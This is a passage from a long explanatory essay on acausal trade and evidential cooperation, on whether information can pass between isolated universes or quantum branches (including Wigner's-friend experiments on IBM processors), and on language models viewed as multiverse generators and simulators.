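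Self-fulfilling proofs can also do harm. Critch and colleagues consider agents that cooperate unless they can prove that the opponent will defect. Two of these agents defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. This happens because a proof of defection brings about the defection. The results don't require unlimited computing power, since Critch (2016) proved a form of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded resources.

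FairBot needlessly cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but not with a program that always cooperates.

For groups, there is a simpler route that uses a lemma by James Payor, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, puts into words. Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Call the group trustworthy if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will, or $\Box x \to x$. Payor's lemma is

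$$\text{if } \vdash \Box(\Box x \to x) \to x, \text{ then } \vdash x$$

A group is trustworthy if verifying that it will cooperate leads it to cooperate. If a group provably cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates. To see why, suppose the group has verified that it will cooperate. A group that cooperates is automatically trustworthy, so the group can verify that too, and by assumption it then cooperates. This shows that the group is trustworthy. Its members can follow the same argument to verify their trustworthiness, and so they cooperate.

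This proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes it as roughly three times as efficient as earlier proofs.

The proofs show that "I will if you will" need not lead to an endless regress, but neither result helps the foresters much as it stands, because they have only probabilities to go on. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that deals based on Löb's theorem handle uncertainty badly, and that a difference in the strength of two agents' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate. Someone can also be confident that their belief about $x$ is accurate while thinking $x$ very unlikely, which has no parallel in Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post doesn't give a working method. Cooper and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large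 neural network, even with access to its code. Simulation, by contrast, works even on programs that nobody understands.

### Relying on similarity

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires neither simulations nor proofs. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combined Hofstadter's superrationality with the idea that we live in a very large universe. Such a universe probably contains agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account. An acausal trader helps you on condition that you do something in return, whereas someone practising ECL helps because helping is evidence that others like them help too.

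Real strangers would be much less alike than Hofstadter's ideal players, but Oesterheld answers that there are a great many of them. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. We also don't have to help the same agents who help us. The foresters could help the composers, who help a third civilisation, which plants forests for the foresters. They only need to reason alike about whether to help.

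But large numbers don't remove the threshold. Some of the agents who reason like the foresters are other foresters, and if these also turn to music, there will be fewer forests. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, weighs the gains from other kinds of agent against the losses from one's own kind compromising. Suppose that there are equally many forester and composer civilisations. If one group of foresters decides to help, let this raise the chance that each composer civilisation helps by $g$, and the chance that each of the other forester civilisations does by $h$. With the earlier costs and benefits, and so many civilisations that the group's own cost is negligible, helping pays when

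$$5g > h$$

So the foresters' correlation with the composers must be more than a fifth as strong as their correlation with other foresters. Both correlations can be tiny, but the condition may fail if the foresters correlate mainly with each other. Oesterheld doubts that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, since agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the ratio, and supporters of ECL disagree about how large it is.

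The gains also shrink quickly as the two sides become less sure of each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, the benefit of resources grows with their square root. Each side devotes less to the other's goals as its belief in the other type falls, and the gains fall roughly in proportion to the square of that belief. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

Agents who want to cooperate still have to decide which outcome to aim for. Oesterheld gives the example of three players with cakes. The first has one vanilla and one strawberry, and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanillas but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry and likes both equally. If the first ends up with two vanillas and a strawberry, the second with a strawberry and the third with two vanillas, everyone is better off. But infinitely many other divisions would do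 the same, and each player must send their cakes without talking to the others.

Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural compromise. It maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have had without a deal. However, it is unclear what "without a deal" means when nobody has negotiated. Some players may also do better by leaving the general compromise and making one among themselves. Treutlein shows that, for some choices of the no-deal outcome, no stable compromise exists. These problems remain open. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosted some of the early work on ECL, but its *Overview* says the topic is not currently a research priority for the group.

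### Norms and shared contracts

Critch thinks it would be more efficient for a civilisation to produce something that many others value than to guess the tastes of one, so he considers one-to-one deals the wrong thing to focus on. He thinks civilisations could also converge on norms by working out what others who reason about the same question would endorse. He calls this "acausal normalcy", and regards moral philosophy as the closest thing to it that humans already do. His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries. An alien civilisation should get our consent before it visits Earth, just as a person should get consent before entering someone else's home. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

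This proposal needs much less information than a trade does, because the foresters no longer have to know about the composers, only what a wide range of civilisations would accept. But respect for boundaries also has ordinary advantages among neighbours, so its popularity on Earth is little evidence that acausal reasoning supports it. Payor's lemma can't identify the right norm either, because it holds whatever $x$ stands for. One commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns that if $x$ is bad, being ready to bring it about because you believe in it is "harmful fatalism".

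Some writers on LessWrong defend a related view, that acausal trade works through small shared contracts. A contract here is a simple computation that each party lets guide part of its behavior. Like the sum on the two distant calculators, it gives the same result wherever anyone runs it. If the parties find and follow the same contract, they don't have to simulate each other's minds or worlds in detail. Laws and social norms coordinate people in a similar way, except that people can tell each other what the laws and norms are.

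One objection is that a vast and complicated stranger might not follow the contract. Defenders reply that the contract could require sacrifices only if it probably has enough followers, much as some fundraising pledges take effect only if enough people sign. This would limit the losses, but someone would still have to estimate the number of followers without being able to observe who has agreed.

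### Too many possible partners

For every civilisation that would reward the foresters for making music, there might be another that would reward them for staying silent. If the two are equally likely and respond equally strongly, the gains cancel out. Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, faces the same difficulty, since different gods might reward opposite things. The number of possible goals probably also grows much faster than any agent's ability to think them through.

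The cancellation would be exact only if opposed goals were equally common, which there is little reason to expect. Evolution favours some goals over others, and agents with very different goals can usually use more resources. Supporters of ECL therefore tend to recommend help that would suit many kinds of agent, such as making future AI systems cooperative towards other value systems. This reasonably answers the objection that we know nothing about strangers' goals, but it is less clear that we know enough to meet the threshold.

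Oesterheld also denies that ECL is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward. If a box holds a million balls, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. In the same way, a small chance of correlating with each of very many agents can add up to near certainty of correlating with some. But the chances have to be mostly independent. If acausal reasoning is a mistake, it is a mistake in every case, so having more agents doesn't reduce that risk.

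### No way to check

The foresters will never find out whether the composers planted anything. Ordinary traders can go to court or refuse to deal again, but Treutlein accepts that nobody can enforce an agreement between separate universes. The usual reply is that if the composers are good at predicting the foresters, they will also predict a plan to back out at the last moment, and won't help foresters who have one.

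The bargain therefore depends on how good the prediction is. A civilisation does best if it seems likely to help and then doesn't, so a predictor must be able to tell whether it really will. The bargain can also fail if the predictor knows too much. If the composers already know for certain what the foresters will do, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, so under ordinary EDT they have no reason to plant trees. They would need to follow a policy that looked good before they found out, as UDT recommends.

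### Threats

Agents who can bargain by modelling each other might also be able to threaten each other. Suppose a third civilisation decides to burn down its own forests unless the foresters make something it wants. The threat is useful only if it makes the foresters more likely to comply. If they would refuse anyway, a good predictor has no reason to threaten them. Always refusing is therefore a fairly good defence, though not against someone who predicts badly or wants to burn the forests anyway.

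Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but doesn't rule it out. In one version of the Nash bargaining solution, the fallback is a "threat point", at which each player does whatever most improves its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the resulting compromise can be worse than an equilibrium in which everyone pursues their own goals. Critch is less worried, and thinks people have come to fear acausal trade mainly because they dwell on the worst cases.

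### If everything is already settled

Some people doubt that there is anything to bargain over in a deterministic multiverse. If the laws of physics settle what happens in every region or branch, the total amount of forest is already fixed. The foresters can't increase it, so writing music in the hope of more trees seems pointless.

However, by the same argument they would have no reason to plant a tree on their own land, since the laws settle that as well. People deliberate without knowing what the laws have settled, by comparing what will be true if they do one thing with what will be true if they do another. The foresters are therefore comparing two complete descriptions of the multiverse, at most one of which is correct. In one, they and agents who reason like them help each other, and in the other nobody does. They are not trying to move forest from one existing branch to another. A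 CDT agent will still deny that this difference between the descriptions gives the foresters a reason to write music, but she would deny it in an indeterministic universe too.

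## Can information pass between separate worlds?

In acausal trade, agents predict each other but never exchange a message. *Acausal communication between isolated universes* asks whether agents without contact could also exchange information. The post describes two creatures in separate universes, here called Iris and Otto. Iris talks to a simpler stand-in for Otto in her universe, and Otto talks to a simpler stand-in for Iris in his. The post assumes that a stand-in always gives the same replies as its original if both receive the same inputs.

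If the two conversations start the same way, they continue the same way. Iris says good morning, and so does her stand-in in the other universe. Otto and his stand-in have now heard the same greeting, so they give the same reply, and so on. Iris hears every word Otto says, although she has spoken only to his stand-in. The originals have richer inner lives than the stand-ins, but the difference never shows in what they say.

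One reader answered that it was reasonable to call this acausal communication, and that the idea didn't need the post's elaborate physics. The post's writer compared it to trade, suggesting that if two agents can do something like trading without contact, perhaps they can also do something like communicating, provided that communication means any transfer of information.

Another reader called acausal communication a contradiction in terms, and argued that even on the looser definition no information passes between worlds. Suppose Iris thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a distant planet has life. She could create a mind from an imagined world where it does, or one from an imagined world where it doesn't. If she chooses between them according to her own estimate, the minds will say the planet has life 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it does, so their answers give her no reason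 to change her estimate. If she chooses in some other proportion and believes what she hears, they will mislead her. On this view, Iris can learn from a created mind only what she could already have worked out.

A third reader worried that noise would make the two conversations diverge, for example if a colleague interrupted Iris but nobody interrupted her stand-in. The writer answered that the two universes might have split from a single one, so that even the interruptions would match.

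### What two sealed calculators share

The first two readers disagree partly because information theory has two different quantities that fit the word "information". One of them, mutual information, measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that goes away, on average, when you learn $X$:

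$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose a technician tosses a fair coin, types 1 + 1 into two identical calculators if it lands heads or 1 + 2 if it lands tails, and seals each calculator in its own room. You know the setup but not how the coin landed. Before you look, the second display is equally likely to show 2 or 3, so your uncertainty about it is one bit. Once you read the first display, you know what the second shows, so the two displays share one bit of mutual information.

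Now suppose that instead of reading the first display, you force it to show 3. The second display doesn't change, and you still don't know whether it shows 2 or 3. *Directed Information* (2026) expresses this difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes $do(X=x)$ for setting $X$ from outside. For the calculators,

$$P(Y=3 \mid X=3) = 1, \qquad P(Y=3 \mid do(X=3)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

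Channel capacity is the other quantity. It is the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver each time they use the channel, if the sender may choose the inputs freely. Since the sender sets the inputs, the definition should use the probabilities that follow from setting them:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid do(x'))}$$

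The expression after "max" is information flow, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) credits to Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. It is mutual information calculated by setting a variable instead of observing it, which removes any link due to a common cause. For the calculators, the top and bottom of the fraction are both one half whatever you do to the first display, so the logarithm is always zero and the capacity is zero too.

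*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) explains why mutual information is easily mistaken for a message. Suppose that $Z$ is a copy of $Y$, and that $X$ always happens to equal $Y$. Then $X$ and $Z$ share a full bit, although the mechanism that produces $Z$ does not use $X$. The probabilities are the same as if a device took in $X$ and produced $Z$. Ay calls this apparent device a "ghost" channel because it exists only in the arithmetic. Iris and Otto have a ghost channel of the same kind, so a table of what Otto says against what Iris hears would look like the record of a perfect telephone line.

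It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and miss a causal effect that exists. In another of Ay's examples, $X$ and $Y$ both take the opposite of $Y$'s last value at every step, so only $Y$ affects what $X$ does next. But the two are always equal, so anyone who has watched $X$ can predict its next value without looking at $Y$. Transfer entropy, a popular measure that counts only the information $Y$ adds to $X$'s own past, is therefore zero, even though the causal effect is as strong as it could be.

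Under the intervention test, Iris can send information to Otto's stand-in but not to Otto. If someone whispers a new line to Iris and she says it, Otto's stand-in reacts to it. In the other universe, Iris's stand-in still says the old line, and Otto answers that.

A follower of FDT could object that this test intervenes in the wrong place. Otto and his stand-in compute the same function, so on the logical graph the capacity between Otto's words and what Iris hears is no longer zero. The twin prisoner's dilemma raises the same dispute over whether such interventions make sense, but accepting them doesn't give Otto a way to pass on news. Suppose he sees a comet and wants to tell Iris about it. His stand-in will mention a comet only if it has seen one too, in which case Iris's universe already had a comet in its sky. FDT might give Otto a reason to speak kindly, since Iris will then hear kind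 words, but it can't help him tell her anything that isn't already reflected in her universe.

### A limit on anything that runs locally

A general result makes the sceptical reader's argument precise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it as the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be some feature of a distant world, $X$ everything that goes into a process here, and $Y$ what comes out. If $W$ is related to $Y$ only by way of $X$, then

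$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

A process's output carries no more information about a distant world than its inputs did. This applies to a telescope, a person thinking, or a language model, whose inputs include whatever shaped its weights.

The proof takes two lines. The information that $X$ and $Y$ together carry about $W$ can be added up in either order:

$$I(W;X) + I(W;Y \mid X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X \mid Y)$$

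The second term on the left is zero because the output is independent of $W$ once the input is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(W;Y)$ can't exceed $I(W;X)$.

Ana and Ben, the neighbours who listen to the same radio forecast, illustrate the limit. Ana's umbrella agrees with the forecast nine times in ten, so the two share about 0.53 bits of information. Ben follows the forecast with the same reliability, and his umbrella agrees with Ana's 82 per cent of the time, so the two umbrellas share about 0.32 bits. They share less because they are connected only through the forecast, which neither neighbour follows perfectly.

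Adding randomness doesn't let information pass between worlds. A machine that prints random letters will eventually print an accurate description of Otto's breakfast. But it is just as likely to print an equally long description of a breakfast he didn't have, and nothing on the page shows which is true. The mutual information between the printout and the breakfast is zero, even when a line happens to match.

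The inequality allows the stand-in's replies to carry information about Otto, but only as much as went into making the stand-in. In the post's version, that information comes from the universe the two halves once shared. Iris would be like someone who owns one of two copies of a letter and can tell from it what the other copy says, because the writer put the same words in both. If the stand-in matched Otto by luck, she would hear the same words but have no reason to think they were anyone's but the stand-in's.

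### Learning about elsewhere by calculating here

A shared past doesn't explain every case in which you can learn about a distant object without receiving anything from it. For example, you can find out what an alien calculator at the far end of the universe shows for 6288 + 1048 by doing the sum yourself.

The data processing inequality still holds, but only because information is measured as if every reasoner had unlimited time to think. A sum has only one possible answer, so its entropy is zero before anyone works it out, and calculating it adds no information. Yet people and machines do learn things by calculating, which Finzi and colleagues treat as a paradox about information in general. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. By the usual measures it learned almost nothing, because the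 rules and the learning procedure together make up a short program that already determined the result.

They resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing time. The best model of the data is the one that runs within this limit and gives the shortest total length for the model plus the data encoded with it. The unpredictability that remains under this model is the time-bounded entropy. They call the length of the model epiplexity, and it measures how much structure the observer can find. Both quantities depend on how much computing the observer can do.

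With this definition, a calculation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a much longer one that looks random to any reasonably fast test. If it stretches $k$ bits to $n$ bits, the ordinary entropy of the result is still at most $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to such fast methods, the entropy is nearly $n$. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

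Their experiments with cellular automata show that the kind of calculation matters. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a simple rule determined a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps from random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Three rules that are about equally short to write down gave different results. For rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little structure to find. For rule 30, they made no progress, so the last row was pure noise to them. For rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they found more structure.

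Suppose Iris knows that some distant region consists of a row of 64 cells under rule 54. By running the rule at home, she can learn which patterns tend to appear there and how they move, without ever visiting the region. If she also knows the first row, she can work out the last one. But if the first row was random and she doesn't know it, no amount of computing will reduce her 64 bits of uncertainty about it. She also had to learn from somewhere that the region exists and follows rule 54.

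The sceptical reader on LessWrong accepted that you can learn things, such as the millionth digit of pi, by simulating a mind that knows them, but argued that creating a mind guaranteed to know the digit is as hard as computing it. The reader added that creating a mind that knows many such things amounts to building an artificial intelligence, and that talking to it is ordinary communication with something in your own universe. The post's writer replied that if you could prove that a simple simulation gives the same outputs as some complicated universe, running the simulation would tell you about that universe with far less computation than simulating the universe itself.

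That would be a real gain even if Iris can learn only what she could already work out in principle, because that may be far more than she would ever work out in practice. But the gain comes from her own computing and from the proof. Otto contributes nothing, since Iris would learn just as much about what a person like him would say if he had never existed.

### A message between quantum branches

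The sender does make a difference in a proposal from physics, where the "worlds" are the branches of Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. The usual view is that branches can't communicate, because quantum theory is linear. If a system is in a combination of two states $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$, any physical operation $U$ acts on each part as though the other weren't there:

$$U(a\,\psi_0 + b\,\psi_1) = a\,U\psi_0 + b\,U\psi_1$$

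The squared sizes of $a$ and $b$ give the weights of the two branches. In 1991 the physicist Joseph Polchinski showed that a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics could allow something like a telephone between branches, but experiments have found no sign of nonlinearity. In 1997 R. Plaga suggested that people in one branch could excite a trapped ion and their counterparts in the other branch could then detect the change. But exciting the ion ties its state to the branch where that happens, so people in the other branch find the ion unchanged.

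In January 2026 the physicist Maria Violaris proposed a method that stays within ordinary linear quantum theory. It uses a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961. Wigner's friend sits in a perfectly sealed laboratory and measures a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1. The qubit starts in an equal combination of the two. For Wigner, who is outside, the whole laboratory then enters a combination of two branches, one with a friend who saw 0 and one with a friend who saw 1. Violaris supposes that Wigner can carry out any quantum operation on the laboratory, including the friend's brain.

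1. Writing: in each branch, the friend thinks of a message and writes it on a sheet of paper.
2. Uncomputation: Wigner runs the friend's thinking backwards, which returns her and the laboratory to how they were just after the measurement. He leaves the writing on the paper.
3. Branch swap: he flips the qubit and every record of the result, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. The paper again stays as it is.
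4. Recomputation: he runs the friend's thinking forwards again. She thinks of the same message as before, but the paper in front of her now carries the message from the other branch.

If the friend who saw 0 writes "sun" and the friend who saw 1 writes "rain", the steps go as follows.

| After | Friend whose record shows 0 | Friend whose record shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Remembers "sun", paper has "sun" | Remembers "rain", paper has "rain" |
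| Uncomputation | Remembers no message, paper has "sun" | Remembers no message, paper has "rain" |
| Branch swap | Remembers no message, paper has "rain" | Remembers no message, paper has "sun" |
| Recomputation | Remembers "sun", paper has "rain" | Remembers "rain", paper has "sun" |

Wigner never has to read either message, but he has to know exactly how the two friends differ to swap them. Once they have started thinking, they differ in too many ways for him to list. Undoing the thinking leaves only the difference in the measurement result, which he set up himself.

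In this version, each friend loses the memory of her message only until Wigner restores it. In the first version of the protocol, only the friend who saw 1 wrote a message, and Wigner permanently erased her memory of it before the swap. She ended up with a blank sheet. The swap keeps memory and paper together, so without the erasure, the friend who found the message would have remembered writing it herself.

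In *Wigner's Friend as a Circuit*, Altman (2026) ran a five-qubit form of the first version on an IBM quantum processor, 20,000 times for each kind of measurement. One qubit represented the friend. Visibility, a score that is 1 when the written message always goes with a single branch label, was 0.877, so the label was the same in about 94 per cent of the runs in which the paper held the message. A simulation with the machine's estimated noise gave a visibility of 0.938. A random mixture of the two outcomes could also score well, so Altman measured two more quantities that would be zero for such a mixture, and 1 and −1 for a perfect superposition. They were 0.840 and −0.811.

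Altman describes the result as a transfer between registers in a circuit, "not physical signaling". The registers are groups of qubits on a single chip, and the "branches" are sets of measurement records sorted during analysis by the value of one qubit. Single-world interpretations of quantum mechanics predict the same numbers, as long as they keep the standard predictions, so the experiment is good evidence that the circuit works but no evidence that other branches exist.

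In *Inter-branch message transfer on superconducting quantum processors*, Cogburn (2026) tested the same protocol on four IBM processors with messages of up to 32 bits. The easiest 32-bit message, a single 1 followed by 0s, arrived intact between about 7 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the machine. Messages made entirely of 1s needed longer circuits. The best processor could deliver these messages more than 10 per cent of the time at lengths of up to 24 bits, and the weakest only up to 4 bits.

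Unlike the sealed calculators, this protocol passes the intervention test, because changing what the friend in one branch writes changes what the friend with the other record reads. With perfect equipment, an $n$-bit sheet of paper would have a capacity of $n$ bits. But the effect depends on Wigner. When Cogburn left out the branch swap and kept the rest of the circuit, the message didn't reach the other branch. Someone has to act physically on both branches, so the link is causal, though unusual. No one can play Wigner's role for Iris and Otto, because by assumption nothing can act on both of their universes.

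Whether the message passes between worlds at all is also debatable. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the part of the quantum state in which the friend wrote "rain" evolves independently of the rest. At the end, that part contains a friend who remembers seeing 0 and writing "sun" but holds a sheet that says "rain". Wigner made her by rewriting the record of the friend who saw 1. She would exist even if the qubit had been in state 1 from the start and no friend had ever seen 0. One of Cogburn's tests fits this description. When the qubit began with unequal chances of 0 and 1, the swap exchanged the weights of the two labels, and the part of the state with the message kept its original weight. So one can say either that a message reached the friend who saw 0 or that Wigner gave the writer of the message someone else's memories. The physics is the same either way, and the choice depends on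 what makes a later friend the same person as an earlier one.

Wigner also has to act while the branches can still interfere. Cogburn simulated increasingly different versions of the friend by adding 16 qubits and letting more of them differ between the branches. Each difference added an operation to the swap, and the transfer got worse on every processor as the differences increased. In a real room, decoherence would set in almost at once. Wigner would have to find and reverse every trace of the measurement result in the air and light, which would be impossible if some of the light had already left through a window, because he could never catch up with it.

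## In what sense does a language model contain many worlds?

A "world" in a language model is one way a text could continue. Reynolds and McDonell were referring to these branches when they called language models multiverse generators in 2021. The branches are different continuations of one document, so anyone can move between them. In 2022 Janus added the simulator picture, in which the model is a general rule for continuing text, and the rule produces the characters and scenes in the text.

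### A tree two tokens deep

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the opening "Billy woke up in a" to show how a single word can determine what a story is about. Suppose a model continues it with these invented probabilities.

```
Billy woke up in a
├── hotel (0.7)
│   ├── room (0.8)        0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
│   └── lobby (0.2)       0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
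└── spaceship (0.3)
    ├── bound (0.6)       0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
    └── orbiting (0.4)    0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
```

The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation of $N$ tokens,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probabilities of the four branches add up to 1. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion branches of length two, although nearly all of them have negligible probability.

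Janus built the writing tool Loom to explore such trees. According to an earlier version of the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the usual services at the time returned only one continuation for each prompt. Loom requests several, and the user chooses which to continue. The notes to socketteer's *loom* code also describe a "block multiverse" mode, with buttons labelled "Wavefunction" and "Propagate". Clicking on a block "renormalizes" the display, so the block becomes the new starting point. The labels come from physics, but the operation is ordinary conditional probability. If you clicked on "spaceship", its two branches would count as 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.18 and 0.12, because each is divided by 0.3, the probability of "spaceship".

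### The rule and what it produces

Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and the failure is evidence about the student, not about the laws. In the same way, a model can produce one character who knows a fact and another who doesn't, so a character's ignorance doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Janus calls the model the simulator and the things in its text simulacra.

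In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) define the simulator slightly differently, as the base model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can appear to have them, and that the characters "only come into being when the simulator is run".

This distinction helped Janus write better prompts. GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like the output of a Python sorting command than when it asked for a sorted list. A plain request might lead the model to continue the text as a person would, and so to make mistakes a person would make.

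Some readers also misunderstood the word "simulator" to mean that the network contains a working model of the writer, which it runs forward to find the next word. Critics answer with the example of a document that gives a hash and then the password it was computed from. A hash is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the document had the password first, so imitating that person's steps doesn't help a predictor that sees only the hash. Critics also point out that large models contain more knowledge than any single writer they could be imitating.

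Defenders of the view that a language model is a simulator reply that it simulates text. The words so far are the state of the simulation, and the model is the rule that takes one state to the next. This reply seems right, but it makes the view much more modest. The view then describes how the output behaves and leaves open what happens inside the network, so a story about Billy's spaceship is no evidence that the model contains a detailed replica of the ship.

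### Comparison with quantum branches

Janus likened the tree to the branches in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. The likeness is real but limited.

| | Everett's branches | Branches of a text |
|---|---|---|
| One state has several successors | Yes | Yes |
| The weights add up to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives can cancel out | Yes, until decoherence separates them | No |
| Every branch happens | Yes | No, only those that someone samples |
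| What sets the weights | The quantum state | The network, the prompt and the sampling settings |

Quantum mechanics differs from ordinary chance because amplitudes can cancel. Suppose an electron can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits, with amplitude ½ through one and −½ through the other. If only one slit is open, the chance that the electron arrives there is the square of its amplitude, or ¼. If both are open, the amplitudes add up to zero and no electron arrives there. A language model's probabilities are never negative, so its branches can't cancel each other. The chance that Billy's story ends happily is the sum of the probabilities of all the branches with happy endings.

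In Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, the branches we don't see also happen. But if the program draws "hotel" as the next word, the language model doesn't calculate the probabilities of the words that could have followed "spaceship". The weights and the prompt determine those probabilities, much as arithmetic determines the answer to a sum that nobody has done, but they aren't calculated until someone runs the model on that branch.

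Users can also change the weights of the branches with a setting called temperature, which has no counterpart in Everett's theory. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "hotel" from 0.70 to about 0.84.

### Uncertainty about the author

Part of the spread in the tree comes from not knowing who wrote the prompt. The earlier version of the *Preface* describes the model as simulating a weighted mixture of the processes that might have produced the text. Suppose an ideal predictor thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a realistic novelist wrote Billy's opening and a one-third chance that a science-fiction writer did. The novelist would write "hotel" 95 per cent of the time and the science-fiction writer 20 per cent of the time. Then

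$$P(\text{hotel}) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) = 0.70$$

If you put the novelist's name at the top of the page, the figure rises to 0.95. The remaining 0.05 reflects the novelist's own unpredictability.

Suppose the program draws "spaceship". If a person had written the word, the chance that the author writes science fiction would rise from one third to eight ninths. The predictor continues the story using the higher probability, even though a random number chose the word and the draw reveals nothing about who wrote the opening. Each draw is an intervention that the model treats as evidence, which helps explain how a random draw can settle a story's genre.

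Shanahan and colleagues use "superposition" to mean a probability distribution over the characters that still fit the text so far. A physicist would call this a mixture, which is what Altman's additional measurements on the quantum processor were designed to rule out.

In other cases there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about. Shanahan and colleagues consider a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. A person would choose one and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If you give up and ask what the object was, it names one that fits. Regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students play a shortened version of this game. The paper compares the chatbot to a player in the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version",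 where nobody picks a word beforehand and each answer only has to be consistent with the previous ones. This is probably the closest the tree comes to quantum measurement, since the reply doesn't reveal an object that was already there. But ordinary random draws are enough to explain why the object can change.

### Would a chess engine also be a multiverse generator?

One reader of Janus's work worried that the multiverse picture is compelling mainly because people read so much into text. A chess engine can also be described as a multiverse generator, though few people would find that profound. The engine scores the moves available in each position, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, so that two moves with scores of 1 and 0 get about 0.73 and 0.27. Repeating this for every later position gives an enormous branching structure.

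The objection is right that branching alone is unremarkable. A base model is distinctive because its probabilities estimate how a particular kind of text would continue, whereas a chess engine's scores measure how good a move is. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, a strong engine searches for the best move rather than the one Carlsen would play. A base model given the first page of a sermon predicts how that sermon would continue, whether it is good or bad. This flexibility is interesting, but the word "multiverse" does little to explain it.

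A later LessWrong post kept the quantum analogy but replaced Everett's interpretation with others, in which the present depends on the future as well as the past. Its writer imagined one tree growing forwards from a prompt and another growing backwards from a chosen ending, with the most useful texts on the paths they share. Since searching for such paths would take a lot of computation, the writer suggested training a second model to predict text in reverse, which would show what tends to lead to a given ending, and using both models to produce training data.

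That may be a reasonable way to make data, but no influence would travel back from the future. The reverse model would learn from finished documents which openings tend to come before which endings. In the small tree above, you can infer from "room" that the previous word was "hotel", though "room" didn't cause it.

### Finding the forks

Bigelow and colleagues also used the tree to test whether single tokens can decide how a model's answer turns out. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer. At each position in it, they tried every alternative token to which the model gave a reasonably high probability, and generated a batch of new continuations from each one. A second model extracted the final answers, which the researchers weighted by probability to see how the likely outcome changed from token to token.

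"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" reports many "forking tokens" across seven tasks, where choosing a different token leads to a very different result. Some are unsurprising, such as the year when the model is naming the British head of state. If it writes 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. Others are as slight as a punctuation mark, or "that" in place of "who". In one question about a film, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the probability suddenly shifted to Mia Sara, an incorrect answer.

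The tree shows that the model was likely to get the answer right until a few words before the end, by which point a mistake was almost certain. A single reply can therefore be a poor guide to what a model would usually say, so it is often worth sampling several.

### Are the branches linked?

Once the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed, separate drafts are independent draws, provided that each uses fresh random numbers. For two drafts $y$ and $y'$,

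$$P(y, y' \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(y' \mid x)$$

The chance that two drafts of Billy's story both start in a spaceship is therefore 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If you learn that the first draft starts in one, the chance that the second does too is still 0.3.

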